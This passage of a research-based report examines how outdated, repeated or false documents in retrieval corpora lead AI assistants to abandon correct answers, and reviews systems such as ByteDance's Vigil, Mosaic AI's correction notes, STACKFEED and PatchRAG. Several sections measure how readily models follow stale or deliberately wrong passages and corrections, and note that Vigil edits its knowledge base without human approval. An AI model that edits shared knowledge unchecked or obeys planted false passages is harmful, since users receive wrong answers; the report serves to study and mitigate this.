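In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty. Putting the newest passage first raised the largest model's score to 88.0% but lowered Qwen's to 40.8%, so an operator can't assume one ordering suits every model.

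An outdated document can make even a strong model abandon a correct answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official sources had reversed an earlier answer. They asked each model the questions without any documents, then repeated those it answered correctly with one outdated document. With a neutral label and no instruction to trust it, the document overturned 30% of correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. An instruction to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, which got at least 92% of the questions right unaided, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document.

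The researchers also found that stating when a rule ended helped models stop applying it. For 50 of the reversals, they showed four models the same old text and changed only the stated date of the question. The models mostly gave the same answer whether or not the rule still applied. When the prompt also said when the rule had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. An airline that has to keep an old article should therefore write "this rule ended on 1 March" in it rather than rely on a publication date. A later case, Mosaic AI's correction notes, involves storing a correction beside the text it corrects.

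#### When several passages repeat the old rule

A wrong answer does more harm when more documents repeat it. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, gave Llama 3.3 70B questions with two correct answers, each backed by one document, and then added up to three documents that supported a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 46% with the standard method, which puts all the documents in one prompt. The researchers' own method gives each document to a separate copy of the model and has the copies debate. It was more accurate at every level of misinformation, but its accuracy also fell.

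Copies of one rule shouldn't count as independent evidence, but models may treat them that way. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested four models that answered contested yes-or-no questions and then read up to ten documents opposing their initial answer. Distinct documents changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, while paraphrases of a single document changed it in 70% to 77%.

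The danger is probably smaller with only two leftover copies. In the same experiment, Llama 3.1 70B responded more to distinct documents than to paraphrases when it had only one or two, and paraphrases had the greater effect only as the number grew. Repetition also had less effect when the model started with one document on each side, as it would if the search had found the corrected policy page.

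Ahmed and colleagues tested almost exactly the airline's situation, with one current document and two outdated ones. A ranking step that considered dates reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could make it favour the old text.

#### Catching a conflict before it enters the corpus

An operator can also check for contradictions when someone adds a document. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system that compares each new passage with similar existing ones. If a language model detects a conflict, a person decides which passage to keep, and the system logs the decision. They tested it on 100 documents, each with an original version and a version with altered facts, using a simulated reviewer that always resolved real conflicts correctly.

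The check reduced the share of affected questions for which an altered passage reached the answering model, GPT-4o mini, from 85% to 18%. The altered passages had cut accuracy from 66.5% to 61.0% under one ranking method and from 62.5% to 51.0% under another. The check recovered 2.5 and 5.5 points respectively, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Even without the check, the model repeated an altered fact in no more than 3.5% of its answers to the affected questions. Under the second ranking method, it declined to answer more often instead. The altered facts were random substitutions, however, and the researchers suggest that implausible ones are easy to reject. A real former rule is much more believable, so the low rate may be less reassuring than it looks next to the results of Ahmed and colleagues.

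The passages that the check missed typically differed only in one name or number, which the model detected but classed as unimportant. This weakness matters for refund rules. The whole check would have caught about 60% of real contradictions from Wikipedia. A company that uses such a tool still needs someone to search directly for the old number.

### What carries over to a company's articles

The measured rates don't transfer well to company knowledge bases. Medical reviewers have to wait for new trials, and Stack Overflow's users don't control the software they write about. An airline sets its own fares and knows in advance when an article will become wrong, so it could keep unnoticed decay far below 2% a month. A software company that changes its menus every fortnight might exceed that rate even with diligent staff. Wikipedia's 3.3% doesn't transfer either, because a company has fewer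 writers but may also have fewer readers looking for mistakes.

The experiments on outdated passages probably carry over better, and the effect could be stronger inside a company. Ahmed and colleagues counted only questions that the model could already answer, but a model usually has no reliable memory of an airline's internal rules to check an old article against. Operators also tend to tell the assistant to rely on their documents, as GOV.UK Chat's prompt does, which is similar to the instruction that roughly doubled the share of overturned answers. This instruction is sensible when the corpus is well kept, but it makes any outdated articles left there more dangerous.

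There are differences in the other direction. The outdated passages in HoH are earlier versions of the current articles, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the two are very similar. A company's outdated texts may be worded quite differently from the current ones, which could make them easier for the model to tell apart but harder for staff to find. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which may handle conflicting passages better. A company can also delete its old texts, whereas the operator of a public search engine usually can't delete old pages from the sites that host them.

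A company can measure its own decay rate without much machinery. Subject experts draw a random sample of articles, correct any that are wrong, and check the same articles again six months later. An article that someone had to correct in between also counts as having gone wrong. If 45 out of 400 articles had done so, the monthly rate would be

r = −ln(1 − 45/400)/6,

or about 2%, with a 95% margin running from roughly 1.4% to 2.6%. The sample has to include articles that nobody opens, since review by use provides no information about them. How many of them are already wrong also depends on how long ago someone last checked them. At 2% a month, about 38% of the articles that were right two years ago, and that nobody has checked since, would now be wrong. An assistant that searches the whole corpus could retrieve any of them.

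## ByteDance's Vigil: an assistant that edits its own knowledge base

In KCS, a support agent reviews an article by using it. ByteDance uses a language model for much of that reviewing. *Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026) describes Vigil, an assistant that joins customer support chats on Volcano Engine, the company's cloud platform. Vigil builds its knowledge base from those chats, and a model then decides which entries to keep, delete or rewrite. The design it describes does not require a person to approve edits.

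Vigil starts working when a human analyst joins a chat, which is when most support bots leave. It checks each new customer message for a question about the platform. If it finds one, it rewrites the question to make sense on its own, searches a set of documents and a store of question-and-answer pairs from earlier chats, and drafts a reply. It sends nothing if the sources are inadequate or the reply closely resembles one it has already sent in that chat. Otherwise, the reply appears on a card that identifies it as machine-written, links to its sources, and has an "Accept" button.

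### Where the entries come from

When Vigil has no answer, the analyst has to provide one. A model then extracts the solution from the chat and stores it as a new question-and-answer pair. When someone clicks Accept on one of Vigil's answers, Vigil stores that answer as a new pair. It also opens links that people share in the chat, such as links to manuals, and stores the relevant content.

The benefit is speed. In June 2025 a host machine failed, and the automatic procedure for moving customers off it didn't run. Engineers told the first affected customer to move the service by hand to a reserved host while they prepared a lasting fix. Later that day a second customer reported the same problem, and Vigil suggested the workaround before an analyst replied. A team that takes weeks to publish an article could not have added the workaround to the knowledge base in time.

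The risks differ by source. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst's answer may suit only the customer who asked, and they describe no claim-by-claim check before storage like those at T-Tech and Airbnb, a later case. Vigil writes the accepted answers itself, so any mistake in them becomes a source for later replies. The researchers value linked documents because text typed into a chat soon goes out of date, but a stored extract from a manual can also go out of date, and they describe no step for fetching the page again.

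### Keep, delete or update

If nobody clicks Accept, a reviewing model reads the rest of the conversation and compares it with Vigil's answer and the sources for that answer. It then chooses one of three actions.

| Action | What the later conversation contains | What happens to the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The analyst gives a consistent answer, or nobody returns to the question | Nothing |
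| Delete | The analyst's answer differs significantly, and the sources don't suit the question | Vigil removes them |
| Update | The analyst's answer differs slightly | The model rewrites the question and answer, adding missing background or conditions |

These rules don't cover the case where the sources were right but the answering model misread them. Update wouldn't fit, because the analyst's answer would differ greatly from Vigil's, and Delete wouldn't fit, because the sources would suit the question. The reviewing model still has to choose, and could delete a sound entry.

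#### The file-upload error

In a July 2025 case, Vigil updated its knowledge base after a customer couldn't upload a file and saw only the error code "SignatureDoesNotMatch". The signature is a code that the customer's software computes from the request and a secret key, and the server rejects the upload if it computes a different one. Vigil had no answer, so it used the rest of the chat to store an explanation that the error was common with unofficial software kits and that encoding the file name in a standard format called UTF-8 would fix it.

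When a second customer reported the same error code, Vigil suggested the UTF-8 fix, but the customer didn't accept it. The reviewing model compared the two chats and found that the second customer was using version 2.1.3 of the kit for the Go programming language, which had a known bug in handling access tokens. The same error had a different cause, so the model added these conditions to the entry.

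This was a sensible edit. A KCS agent would have recorded the version under "environment" for the same reason. But the edit helps only if the next customer mentions the version. Under Vigil's prompt, the model may use a source only when its preconditions match the customer's situation, and it may not ask the customer for more information. If a third customer pasted in only the error code, the model would have no way to choose between the two causes and should leave the question to the analyst. Liu and colleagues don't report a third customer, so the case doesn't show whether the improved entry leads to better answers.

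They also don't describe a version history. If the rewritten entry misled someone, an engineer would need the old wording, the two chats behind the change and the reviewing model's reason for it. The links on Vigil's cards lead from an answer to its sources, which is only the first step in tracing the mistake.

### Ten months of use and a test on 300 sessions

ByteDance introduced Vigil on March 13, 2025 and extended it to all support sessions by June 1. By January 16, 2026, it had processed 131,433 sessions, collected 272,325 knowledge entries and sent 136,234 responses. It added nearly 900 entries a day on average, or two for every response. In one month of the first summer, Vigil replied at least once in 40.5% of 22,594 sessions.

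Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on 300 sessions without sensitive data, testing three versions of Vigil on seven models. The first version had no self-improvement module and relied on the model alone. The second collected entries but never reviewed them, and the third was the full system. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, marked each answer correct or incorrect.

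| Model | Model alone | Entries without review | Entries with review | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 (used in production) | 0.154 | 0.409 | 0.591 | 0.182 |
| Seed-1.6-flash | 0.158 | 0.379 | 0.510 | 0.131 |
| GPT-5 | 0.389 | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.087 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.493 | 0.171 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.252 | 0.430 | 0.456 | 0.026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.161 | 0.399 | 0.423 | 0.024 |
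| Qwen-VL-72b | 0.225 | 0.322 | 0.396 | 0.074 |

Review helped every model, which is the best evidence that the loop fixes errors, but the size of the benefit is less certain. If the judge graded one answer per session, the gain of 0.024 for Gemini 2.5 Flash is about seven answers, while the production model's gain is about 55 and is unlikely to be chance. The researchers don't report how often the judge agreed with human analysts, although analysts had labelled answers from the same sample.

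The jump from 0.154 to 0.409 shows that entries from past chats are much better than no entries. The test didn't compare them with articles that staff write and maintain. Liu and colleagues also don't state whether they removed the entries that came from the 300 test sessions. If they didn't, Vigil could sometimes have looked up the analyst's answer to the question it was being tested on.

Even in the full system, about 41% of the production model's answers were wrong, which would mean about 56,000 wrong answers among the 136,234 responses. Vigil's customers are better protected than Moffatt was, since an analyst is in the same chat and can correct the card. The knowledge base is protected only if the analyst actually makes the correction.

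### Does the loop correct itself?

Liu and colleagues call the design a "robust self-correcting feedback loop". They argue that a bad entry will eventually produce an answer that nobody accepts, which "inevitably triggers" an update or deletion. Their rules don't guarantee this, because an unaccepted answer leads to a review, and the review ends in Keep if the conversation moves on to something else.

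An analyst who stays silent may have agreed with the card, been busy, or never read it. Vigil's speed makes silence harder to interpret, because the researchers want its answers to arrive before the analyst has worked out a reply. When that happens, the analyst has less reason to write one, and the reviewing model doesn't get the text it needs for comparison.

Liu and colleagues left a reject button out of Vigil because customers reject answers for very different reasons, such as a small factual slip, an incomplete explanation or a broken link, and often give no feedback even when dissatisfied. The lack of an Accept click is also ambiguous, because people under pressure watch the chat and ignore the buttons. If Vigil discarded everything nobody accepted, it would lose a lot of sound knowledge.

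That is a good reason not to delete unaccepted answers automatically, but a weaker reason to have no reject button. A click could stop the reviewing model from counting the silence that follows as approval, without deleting anything.

Accepted answers go straight into the knowledge base, and the review covers only answers that appear unaccepted. This makes sense when an analyst checks the answer before clicking Accept, but customers can click it too, and they may be happy with an answer that is plausible but wrong. Moffatt, for example, would have had good reason to accept the 90-day reply.

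#### Entries that nobody retrieves

The reviewing model checks an entry only after Vigil has used it in an answer. The Consortium's rule of thumb for KCS, that 20% of articles solve 80% of cases, gives a rough idea of how many entries this leaves out. If each response relied on one entry, the less popular 80% of Vigil's entries, about 218,000, would share some 27,000 uses, or one use for every eight entries. Vigil may draw on several entries per response, which would raise the number of uses, but many entries have probably never been reviewed.

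For example, the engineers expected to replace the June 2025 workaround with a lasting fix within a day, after which the advice to move the service by hand might be unnecessary or wrong. No rule removes the entry then, so it can stay until another customer describes similar symptoms, receives the old advice and the analyst corrects it. An expiry date would solve this for any entry that an analyst describes as temporary.

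Liu and colleagues don't report accuracy over time or how many entries Vigil kept, deleted or updated. The only trend they report is a rise in daily responses between June 23 and July 22, 2025, which they take as a sign that Vigil was successfully accumulating knowledge. It may have been, but a growing store of entries would lead to more answers even if those answers were wrong. A yearly test on fresh sessions, reported with the deletion counts, would show whether Vigil was accumulating knowledge successfully.

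### How many wrong answers before an entry goes

A Keep decision isn't final, because Vigil reviews the entry again whenever it leads to an unaccepted answer. As with human reviewers in KCS, if each wrong use of a faulty entry has a chance c of leading to its removal or repair, the entry produces 1/c wrong answers on average. For Vigil, c is the chance that the later conversation reveals the error and the reviewing model responds correctly. Suppose the model responds correctly to 80% of revealed errors. If conversations reveal half of all errors, c is 0.4 and a faulty entry produces 2.5 wrong answers on average. If they reveal a fifth, c is 0.16 and the average is about six.

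Some evidence supports a range like this. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and in another 9% the signs were mixed. The share with no overt sign fell to 50% in conversations where the user wrote more than once. Newer models failed far less often on a sample of the same questions, but most of their failures were still invisible. The ChatGPT conversations were general chats with no analyst present, so failures should be visible more often in Vigil's conversations.

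Using the average c also underestimates the number of wrong answers when some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the faulty entries contain obvious errors, with c at 0.7, and half contain subtle ones, with c at 0.1. The average c is still 0.4, but the average number of wrong answers per faulty entry is 5.7 instead of 2.5. After five wrong uses each, fewer than 1% of the obvious errors remain, compared with 59% of the subtle ones, so the mistakes left after review are mostly the more convincing ones.

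Accept clicks make this worse, because each one can store the error again. Let a be the chance that a wrong use ends in an Accept click and a new copy, and suppose that each successful review removes one copy. As long as c is greater than a, the average number of wrong answers before the last copy disappears is

1/(c − a).

When c is 0.4, the average rises from 2.5 to 3.3 if a is 0.1, and to 10 if a is 0.3. If people accept wrong answers as often as reviews catch them, the average has no upper limit. Vigil can do better when its search finds several copies at once, because one review can delete them all.

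These values are invented. ByteDance could estimate the real ones by having analysts check a random sample of Keep decisions and accepted answers and count how many were wrong.

### Experiments on agents that copy their own errors

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested what happens when an assistant stores its past work and uses it as examples. One agent wrote code to query health records, another planned short driving routes, and the third identified attacks on a network. The agents started with 100 to 180 stored examples, then worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks. The researchers varied what each agent stored and, in some runs, what it deleted, removing examples that had led to poor results over about five or more uses.

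| What the agent stored and deleted | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Stored everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Stored what a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, and deleted on that model's judgement | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Stored what matched the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
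| The same, and deleted by comparison with right answers | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

This happened because an agent's output closely followed the stored example when the new task resembled the old one. Xiong and colleagues isolated the effect of errors by rerunning the driving agent with correct routes in place of its own stored ones. The gap between the two runs widened over time when the agent had stored everything or relied on a model's approval, but gradually closed when selection was strict.

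The deletion results matter most for Vigil. Deleting examples helped all three agents when the check was reliable, but hurt two of them when the check was a language model's judgement. Vigil's reviewing model has an advantage over that judge because it can often read an analyst's answer, but it loses this advantage when the analyst says nothing. Many of Vigil's entries also come from people, so the problem of copied errors applies most directly to the answers it stores after an Accept click.

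In the same study, periodically deleting examples that the agent had rarely retrieved shrank the memory by 60% to 85% and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. This might be a remedy for unused entries, but at a support desk it could also delete the only answer to a rare but serious fault, so an operator might prefer to have someone check the entries first.

#### Later experiments

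Most of those runs used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, though GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed similar trends on the driving task. Later work with newer models mostly examines stored rules instead of stored answers. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared agents that kept the guidance they had written for a task with agents that discarded it after use. The agents that discarded it did better in all four comparisons. On a simulated household task, Llama 4 Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

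Wang and colleagues also explain how an error could persist after it is deleted. A faulty rule shapes what the agent does, the record of that work goes into memory, and the agent later derives the same faulty rule from the record. Deleting the first rule leaves the record and the second rule in place. Their evidence for this chain is only a correlation. Rules with a suspect ancestor were more often suspect themselves in most of the six settings, but hard tasks could produce the same pattern.

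In a more direct test, the same researchers gave Qwen3-Coder-Next 30 tasks with correct rules, wrong rules or none. It succeeded on 40% with correct rules, 20% with wrong ones and 23% with none. The gap between wrong rules and none is about one task, so the test shows much more clearly that correct rules help than that wrong ones hurt.

Vigil's Delete rule also depends on correctly identifying what caused a failure. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 117 failures in a system that revises its own memory software. Only 34% were traceable to the memory. Another 31% disappeared when the same question was rerun, and most of the rest remained even when the model received the right evidence. If Vigil deletes a source after one bad conversation, it may remove a sound entry because of a chance failure elsewhere. Frequently used entries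 face this risk most often. At a 2% chance of wrongful deletion per use, an entry would last 50 uses on average. Waiting for several failures, as in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, protects good entries but lets bad ones mislead more customers before they are deleted.

Updating has a different weakness, because rewriting stored lessons can make them less useful. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 solved a series of grid puzzles while storing lessons from them. Its final accuracy was 43.2% when it rewrote old lessons in place, 64.0% when it could add and delete lessons but not edit them, and 76.6% when it just kept the solved examples. The stronger GPT-5.5, free to manage its own memory, also declined eventually, rising from 78% without memory to a peak of 80% and then falling to 68% after 400 steps.

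One reason was that repeated rewriting removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. Vigil's edit to the upload entry instead added a condition. Vigil also rewrites an entry only after finding a discrepancy, whereas the puzzle experiment forced an update at every step. But Liu and colleagues also expect repeated updates to make specific answers more general, which is the danger. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) likewise found that broad, vague lessons harmed other tasks more than specific ones did. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original episodes as evidence. If ByteDance stored the original chat with each rewritten entry, the reviewing model or a person could check every new version against what the analyst wrote.

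## Mosaic AI's correction notes: making sure a fix is found

Vigil's reviewing model is meant to keep the right entries in the knowledge base, but they have no effect if the assistant's search doesn't return them. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a memory system for AI agents, gives an example in which the system had stored the news that a man's health had gone from "Excellent" to "Poor". Its top ten search results left this entry out and included an older one recording an improvement from "Good" to "Excellent". In 36 of the system's 39 errors on a test of updated facts, the right information was in the memory but never reached the model writing the answer.

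Even when search finds a correction, the assistant may not use it. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Intel using 210 stored comments, which users had written over the course of a year when they disliked an answer. The researchers asked the assistant 80 reworded versions of the original questions. Search found a relevant comment for 76 of them (95%), but the assistant used the comments in only 61% of its answers. In one case, a user had explained that a manufacturer used only two of three product models, and the assistant still listed all three.

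Mosaic AI tries to solve both problems before it publishes a correction. The company sells AI products to business support teams and is unrelated to Databricks' MosaicML. Its founder is Alon Talmor (Demand Gen Report, *Mosaic AI Debuts Alternative to Agentforce for B2B Support Teams*). *Iterate Until Retrieved* (Hazoom, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tests each correction on the live assistant and rewrites it until search returns it and the assistant cites it.

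### From a complaint to a tested note

Mosaic AI runs two assistants for its customers. One answers typed questions about a company's products, and the other reads support tickets and suggests what the engineer should do next. Each customer has its own corpus, with a median of about 450,000 documents, so a search could return many other documents instead of a new correction.

Much of the feedback, such as "not helpful" or a complaint about tone, contains no fact to record. A language model therefore keeps only comments concrete enough to become a reusable statement. In a sample of 5,000 feedback events, 42.3% of those for the chat assistant and 21.5% of those for the ticket assistant passed this filter. On a separate set, the filter agreed 96.7% of the time with human labels, which recorded whether a comment contained a usable fact but not whether the fact was true.

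In one example, a user asked, "Why can't my analyst reset another teammate's password from the admin panel?" The assistant replied that anyone with access to the panel could reset passwords. The user marked this wrong, explaining that in version 8.2 of the portal only a Workspace Owner could reset them and an Analyst could only view. The model turned the comment into a short note with a title and two sentences, which Hazoom and colleagues call a "factual nugget".

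The model also added five phrases that later users might search for, such as "Can analysts manage other users' credentials?" The next person with the problem may use none of the words in the correction, so these phrases give the search more text to match.

The system then adds the note to the customer's corpus and asks the unchanged assistant four to six questions. One is the original question, and the others are paraphrases that don't appear in the note. The password note failed on "user reset isn't working for my team lead", because a general article about resetting your own password ranked above it.

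After a failure, a language model reads the failed question, the competing documents and the assistant's answer, then rewrites the note. It may change the title, the wording and the added phrases, but its instructions forbid new facts beyond the correction and the material supplied. Here the model specified "another user's password" and explained that people could still reset their own, and the new version passed.

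The method, Iterative Nugget Optimization, allows three rounds of testing. Of 100 notes in the main test, 56 passed in the first round, 32 in the second and 12 in the third.

### How often the assistant finds and uses the notes

Those 100 notes came from real complaints at seven companies. Hazoom and colleagues wrote each note in five ways and tested them on 110 questions from the companies' past traffic. They also tested the five versions on the ticket assistant, using 160 tickets that had received usable corrections.

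| Version of the note | Questions: search returned it | Questions: assistant cited it | Tickets: search returned it | Tickets: assistant cited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain note | 52.3% | 41.3% | 35.1% | 29.7% |
| With the original question reworded | 67.0% | 50.7% | 42.0% | 37.8% |
| With five other likely questions | 67.8% | 52.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| With both kinds of question | 72.9% | 58.9% | 63.3% | 58.5% |
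| Also tested and rewritten | 77.3% | 68.1% | 78.2% | 70.4% |

Search missed nearly half of the plain notes, so an operator that just saves corrections as new articles may be wasting many of them. On chat questions, most of the improvement in retrieval came from adding likely questions to the note. Testing and rewriting then added 4.4 points to retrieval and 9.2 to citation. This raised the cost of a note from about 1.2 cents to 31 cents and the time from 13 seconds to 111, which is still cheap if even one customer avoids a wrong answer. Testing helped more with tickets than with chat questions, because tickets are long, often cover several issues and share fewer words with the correction.

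The figures for real questions may be somewhat too high, because the researchers kept only past questions that two similarity models rated as very close to the original. This would tend to leave out questions from customers who describe the same problem in very different words.

A note that passes its retrieval check may still not be found or cited later. Every note had passed by the third round, but when the researchers asked the original questions again, search returned the notes 97.0% of the time and the assistant cited them 89.1% of the time.

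#### Do the answers improve?

An assistant can cite a note and still give a bad answer, so the researchers used an LLM judge to compare answers based on plain notes with answers based on tested ones. The new question set combined real questions with 300 paraphrases written by a language model. Answers addressed the correction in 73.4% of cases with tested notes and 52.2% with plain ones, a difference unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.003). The share of answers that lost important correct content from the original was 11.6% with tested notes and 15.6% with plain ones. On 100 decisions, the judge agreed closely with the majority of three company annotators.

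Hazoom and colleagues also report that when search returned a note, the assistant used it faithfully in 81% of cases with tested notes and 54.1% with plain ones. That gap looks too large, because over the 410 questions the assistant cited about 87% of the plain notes that search returned and 91% of the tested ones. The faithfulness figures make more sense as shares of all answers, which would mean that nearly all the benefit came from better retrieval.

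Notes written to match many questions might also turn up for unrelated ones. The researchers tested this on 1,400 random customer questions. Search returned a new note for 20 of them, and the assistant cited one for 12. All 20 questions were about the subject of the note returned. This is reassuring for a small collection, but a customer with thousands of notes could have more trouble.

In a live test, the company hid the notes from a random 20% of users for five days. It compared how often the two groups clicked thumbs-up on questions likely to retrieve a note, adjusting for the difference between the groups a week earlier. Approval fell by 11.44% among users who couldn't get the notes (p = 0.055). If the notes made no difference, a gap that large would appear about one time in 18, so the result is only suggestive. Because the test compared notes with no notes, it can't show whether testing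 and rewriting the notes made users happier than plain notes would have.

### Why not edit the document?

Hazoom and colleagues give two reasons for not editing the source documents. First, the documents belong to the customer and often cover a whole procedure, while a complaint usually concerns one detail. Second, an edit is hard to check because changing one sentence can make a later step wrong. A separate note is easy to withdraw without changing the procedure.

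These are good reasons for a supplier working on other companies' documents, but any wrong text stays where it was. The assistant may then receive both versions, which models handle badly. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a model given both the old and new statements answered at most 19 of 74 questions correctly. The test for a new note checks only that the assistant cites it, not that the wrong document no longer appears in the results.

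People also read the documents, and by the reasoning in the Air Canada case, a company is still responsible for a wrong page even if its assistant gives the right answer. The researchers treat outdated text, including notes that become outdated, as beyond their scope.

### STACKFEED: repairing the source

Microsoft's *STACKFEED* (Kirtania, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) edits the documents, starting from failed answers and expert feedback on them. A language model attributes the failures to specific documents, groups similar problems and writes instructions for each document. A separate editing agent for each document then changes, adds or deletes passages. The system reruns a set of questions, scores the answers, and searches alternative sets of edits for the one with the best score.

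One test used the documentation of Pony, a little-known programming language. The page on arrays didn't explain that programmers must put a question mark after a call that looks up an item, because the lookup can fail. The compiler, which served as the expert, kept rejecting the assistant's programs because the question mark was missing. STACKFEED added a section about this to the page, where human programmers would also find it.

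The other tests used two Python libraries, whose code no longer matched the documentation because someone had altered it on purpose, and a set of news articles with outdated facts. These are the results with GPT-4.1:

| Documents | Test questions | Correct before editing | Correct after editing | Coherence of the edits, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony | 45 | 35.4% | 45.6% | 4.6 |
| SciPy (altered) | 98 | 53.4% | 60.8% | 4.0 |
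| TensorFlow (altered) | 26 | 34.6% | 57.6% | 3.7 |
| News articles | 60 | 30.9% | 43.0% | 1.0 |

Accuracy rose in every test, but the tests are small, and the TensorFlow gain is only about six questions. The coherence score is a language model's rating of how well the edits fit the document, and the edits to the news articles got the lowest possible rating. Kirtania and colleagues reply that changing the facts in an article naturally disrupts it, and that accuracy matters more. They may be right, but an out-of-date news article is the closest of these cases to a help page with an old refund rule, so the low rating gives some support to Mosaic AI's worry about editing one sentence in a longer text.

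In a more realistic test, the researchers used STACKFEED to improve a guide for an agent that updates software projects from Java 8 to Java 21. The agent's success rate rose from 58.8% to 61.7% with GPT-4.1. Although STACKFEED was built for editing, it mostly added text. Of its changes to the guide, 15 were new entries, 23 expanded existing ones and only nine corrected incomplete advice.

STACKFEED also assumes that search already finds the right document, so it can't repair a failure like the one in the password example, where a general article outranked the specific one.

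#### Does editing beat adding?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches directly in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*. Both versions of their system stored single facts from new texts. One only added facts. The other, ERASE, also looked for stored facts that the new text contradicted and rewrote them or marked them false.

In invented conversations where a fact had changed once, editing raised accuracy from 51.5% to 59.1% with the Mixtral model and from 62.6% to 65.3% with Llama 3 8B. It brought no clear benefit when the system had to work out the consequences of a change, for instance that someone who changes jobs no longer has the same colleagues. Li and colleagues warn that editing mistakes could compound as the number of edits grows.

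An editor first has to find the text that needs changing, and similarity of wording is a poor guide. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of two notes, one placing a service on port 8000 and the other on port 8080. A search engine would rate them as almost identical, even though they contradict each other. No similarity threshold could separate contradictions from harmless duplicates with more than 67% precision, so at least 33% of the notes an automatic editor flagged as contradictions would be false alarms.

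The edit can also fail without anyone noticing. *StaleBench* (2026) examined a deployed memory system that sometimes marked an entry as updated without changing its text. For 84 of 150 questions, search returned an entry that was marked as updated but still had the old value. A person checking the change log would have believed the fix was in place.

The two approaches work well together. An operator could publish a note on the day of the complaint and send the correction to whoever owns the faulty document. Once the owner had fixed the document, the operator could remove the note and rerun its test questions. If the assistant still answered them correctly, the note would no longer be necessary. This would be a modest addition, because Mosaic AI already stores an owner's name for each note and the original complaint, which is the starting point for the test questions.

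### PatchRAG: a separate memory for corrections

PatchRAG, a system from Qualcomm, also leaves the documents as they are, but it keeps corrections in a memory of their own. Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, store each correction as a question, the right answer and a supporting passage. When a new question q arrives, PatchRAG compares it with both the stored question qᵢ and the stored passage cᵢ:

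score = λ · sim(q, qᵢ) + (1 − λ) · sim(q, cᵢ).

Here sim is cosine similarity, and λ sets how much each comparison counts. The researchers used 0.5, which weights the comparisons equally. The corrections with the highest scores go into the prompt as worked examples, so they take effect as soon as someone stores them.

The researchers tested this with Llama 3 8B on three public sets of questions. Adding corrections raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.3. A method that retrained the model on the same corrections raised it from 52.5 to 57.3 and took longer.

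Most of the gain came from comparing questions with questions. On HotpotQA, one of the three sets, ordinary search, which compares the question only with passages, gained almost nothing from the corrections, while a search that compared questions with questions gained 21 points. The likely questions in Mosaic AI's notes probably work for the same reason. Comparing questions depends on a search that recognises similar meanings; with simple keyword search, the average gain across the three sets was only 1.3 points.

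These results are close to a best case. The researchers made each correction from a paraphrase of a test question, so every test question had a matching correction. The passages behind the corrections also came from the same collection that the assistant searched, so the main test didn't require a correction to override an outdated document. Intel's assistant has a similar separate memory of comments from real users, and it used them in 61% of its answers. Pelc and colleagues suspect that the model can overlook comments that are just pasted into the prompt.

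A separate memory makes corrections easy to list and switch off. But it is one more collection to maintain, and Bang and colleagues leave open how to reconcile corrections that conflict over time. Hazoom and colleagues didn't run PatchRAG or STACKFEED on their own data, so anyone choosing between the three designs has to rely on separate tests with different models and documents.

### Could a wrong correction become entrenched?

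Mosaic AI's test checks whether search returns a note and the assistant cites it, but not whether the note is true. If the user who complained was mistaken, the documents that outrank the note are correct, and the system will rewrite the note until it ranks above them.

Experiments suggest that models follow wrong corrections easily. Bang and colleagues replaced some of the answers in PatchRAG's memory with wrong ones. With a quarter of the answers wrong, all three scores were still higher than before any corrections. With half wrong, the HotpotQA score fell from 52.5 to 42.6, below its pre-correction score of 44.8. With three-quarters wrong, the score on a second set also fell below its pre-correction level. A loop can therefore tolerate some bad corrections and still help on average, but some customers will still receive the bad ones.

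Wording also affects whether a model uses a correction. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, gave Llama 3.1 8B an outdated text together with an update. The model used over nine-tenths of the updates that named the question they answered, but only a tenth of those that gave just a labelled value. It followed false updates nearly as readily as true ones if they named the question. Mosaic AI's notes contain likely questions by design, which would probably help false notes as well as true ones. The effect may be weaker in a product like Mosaic AI's, because Shepard tested one small model that worked from a saved reading of the text instead of ordinary search.

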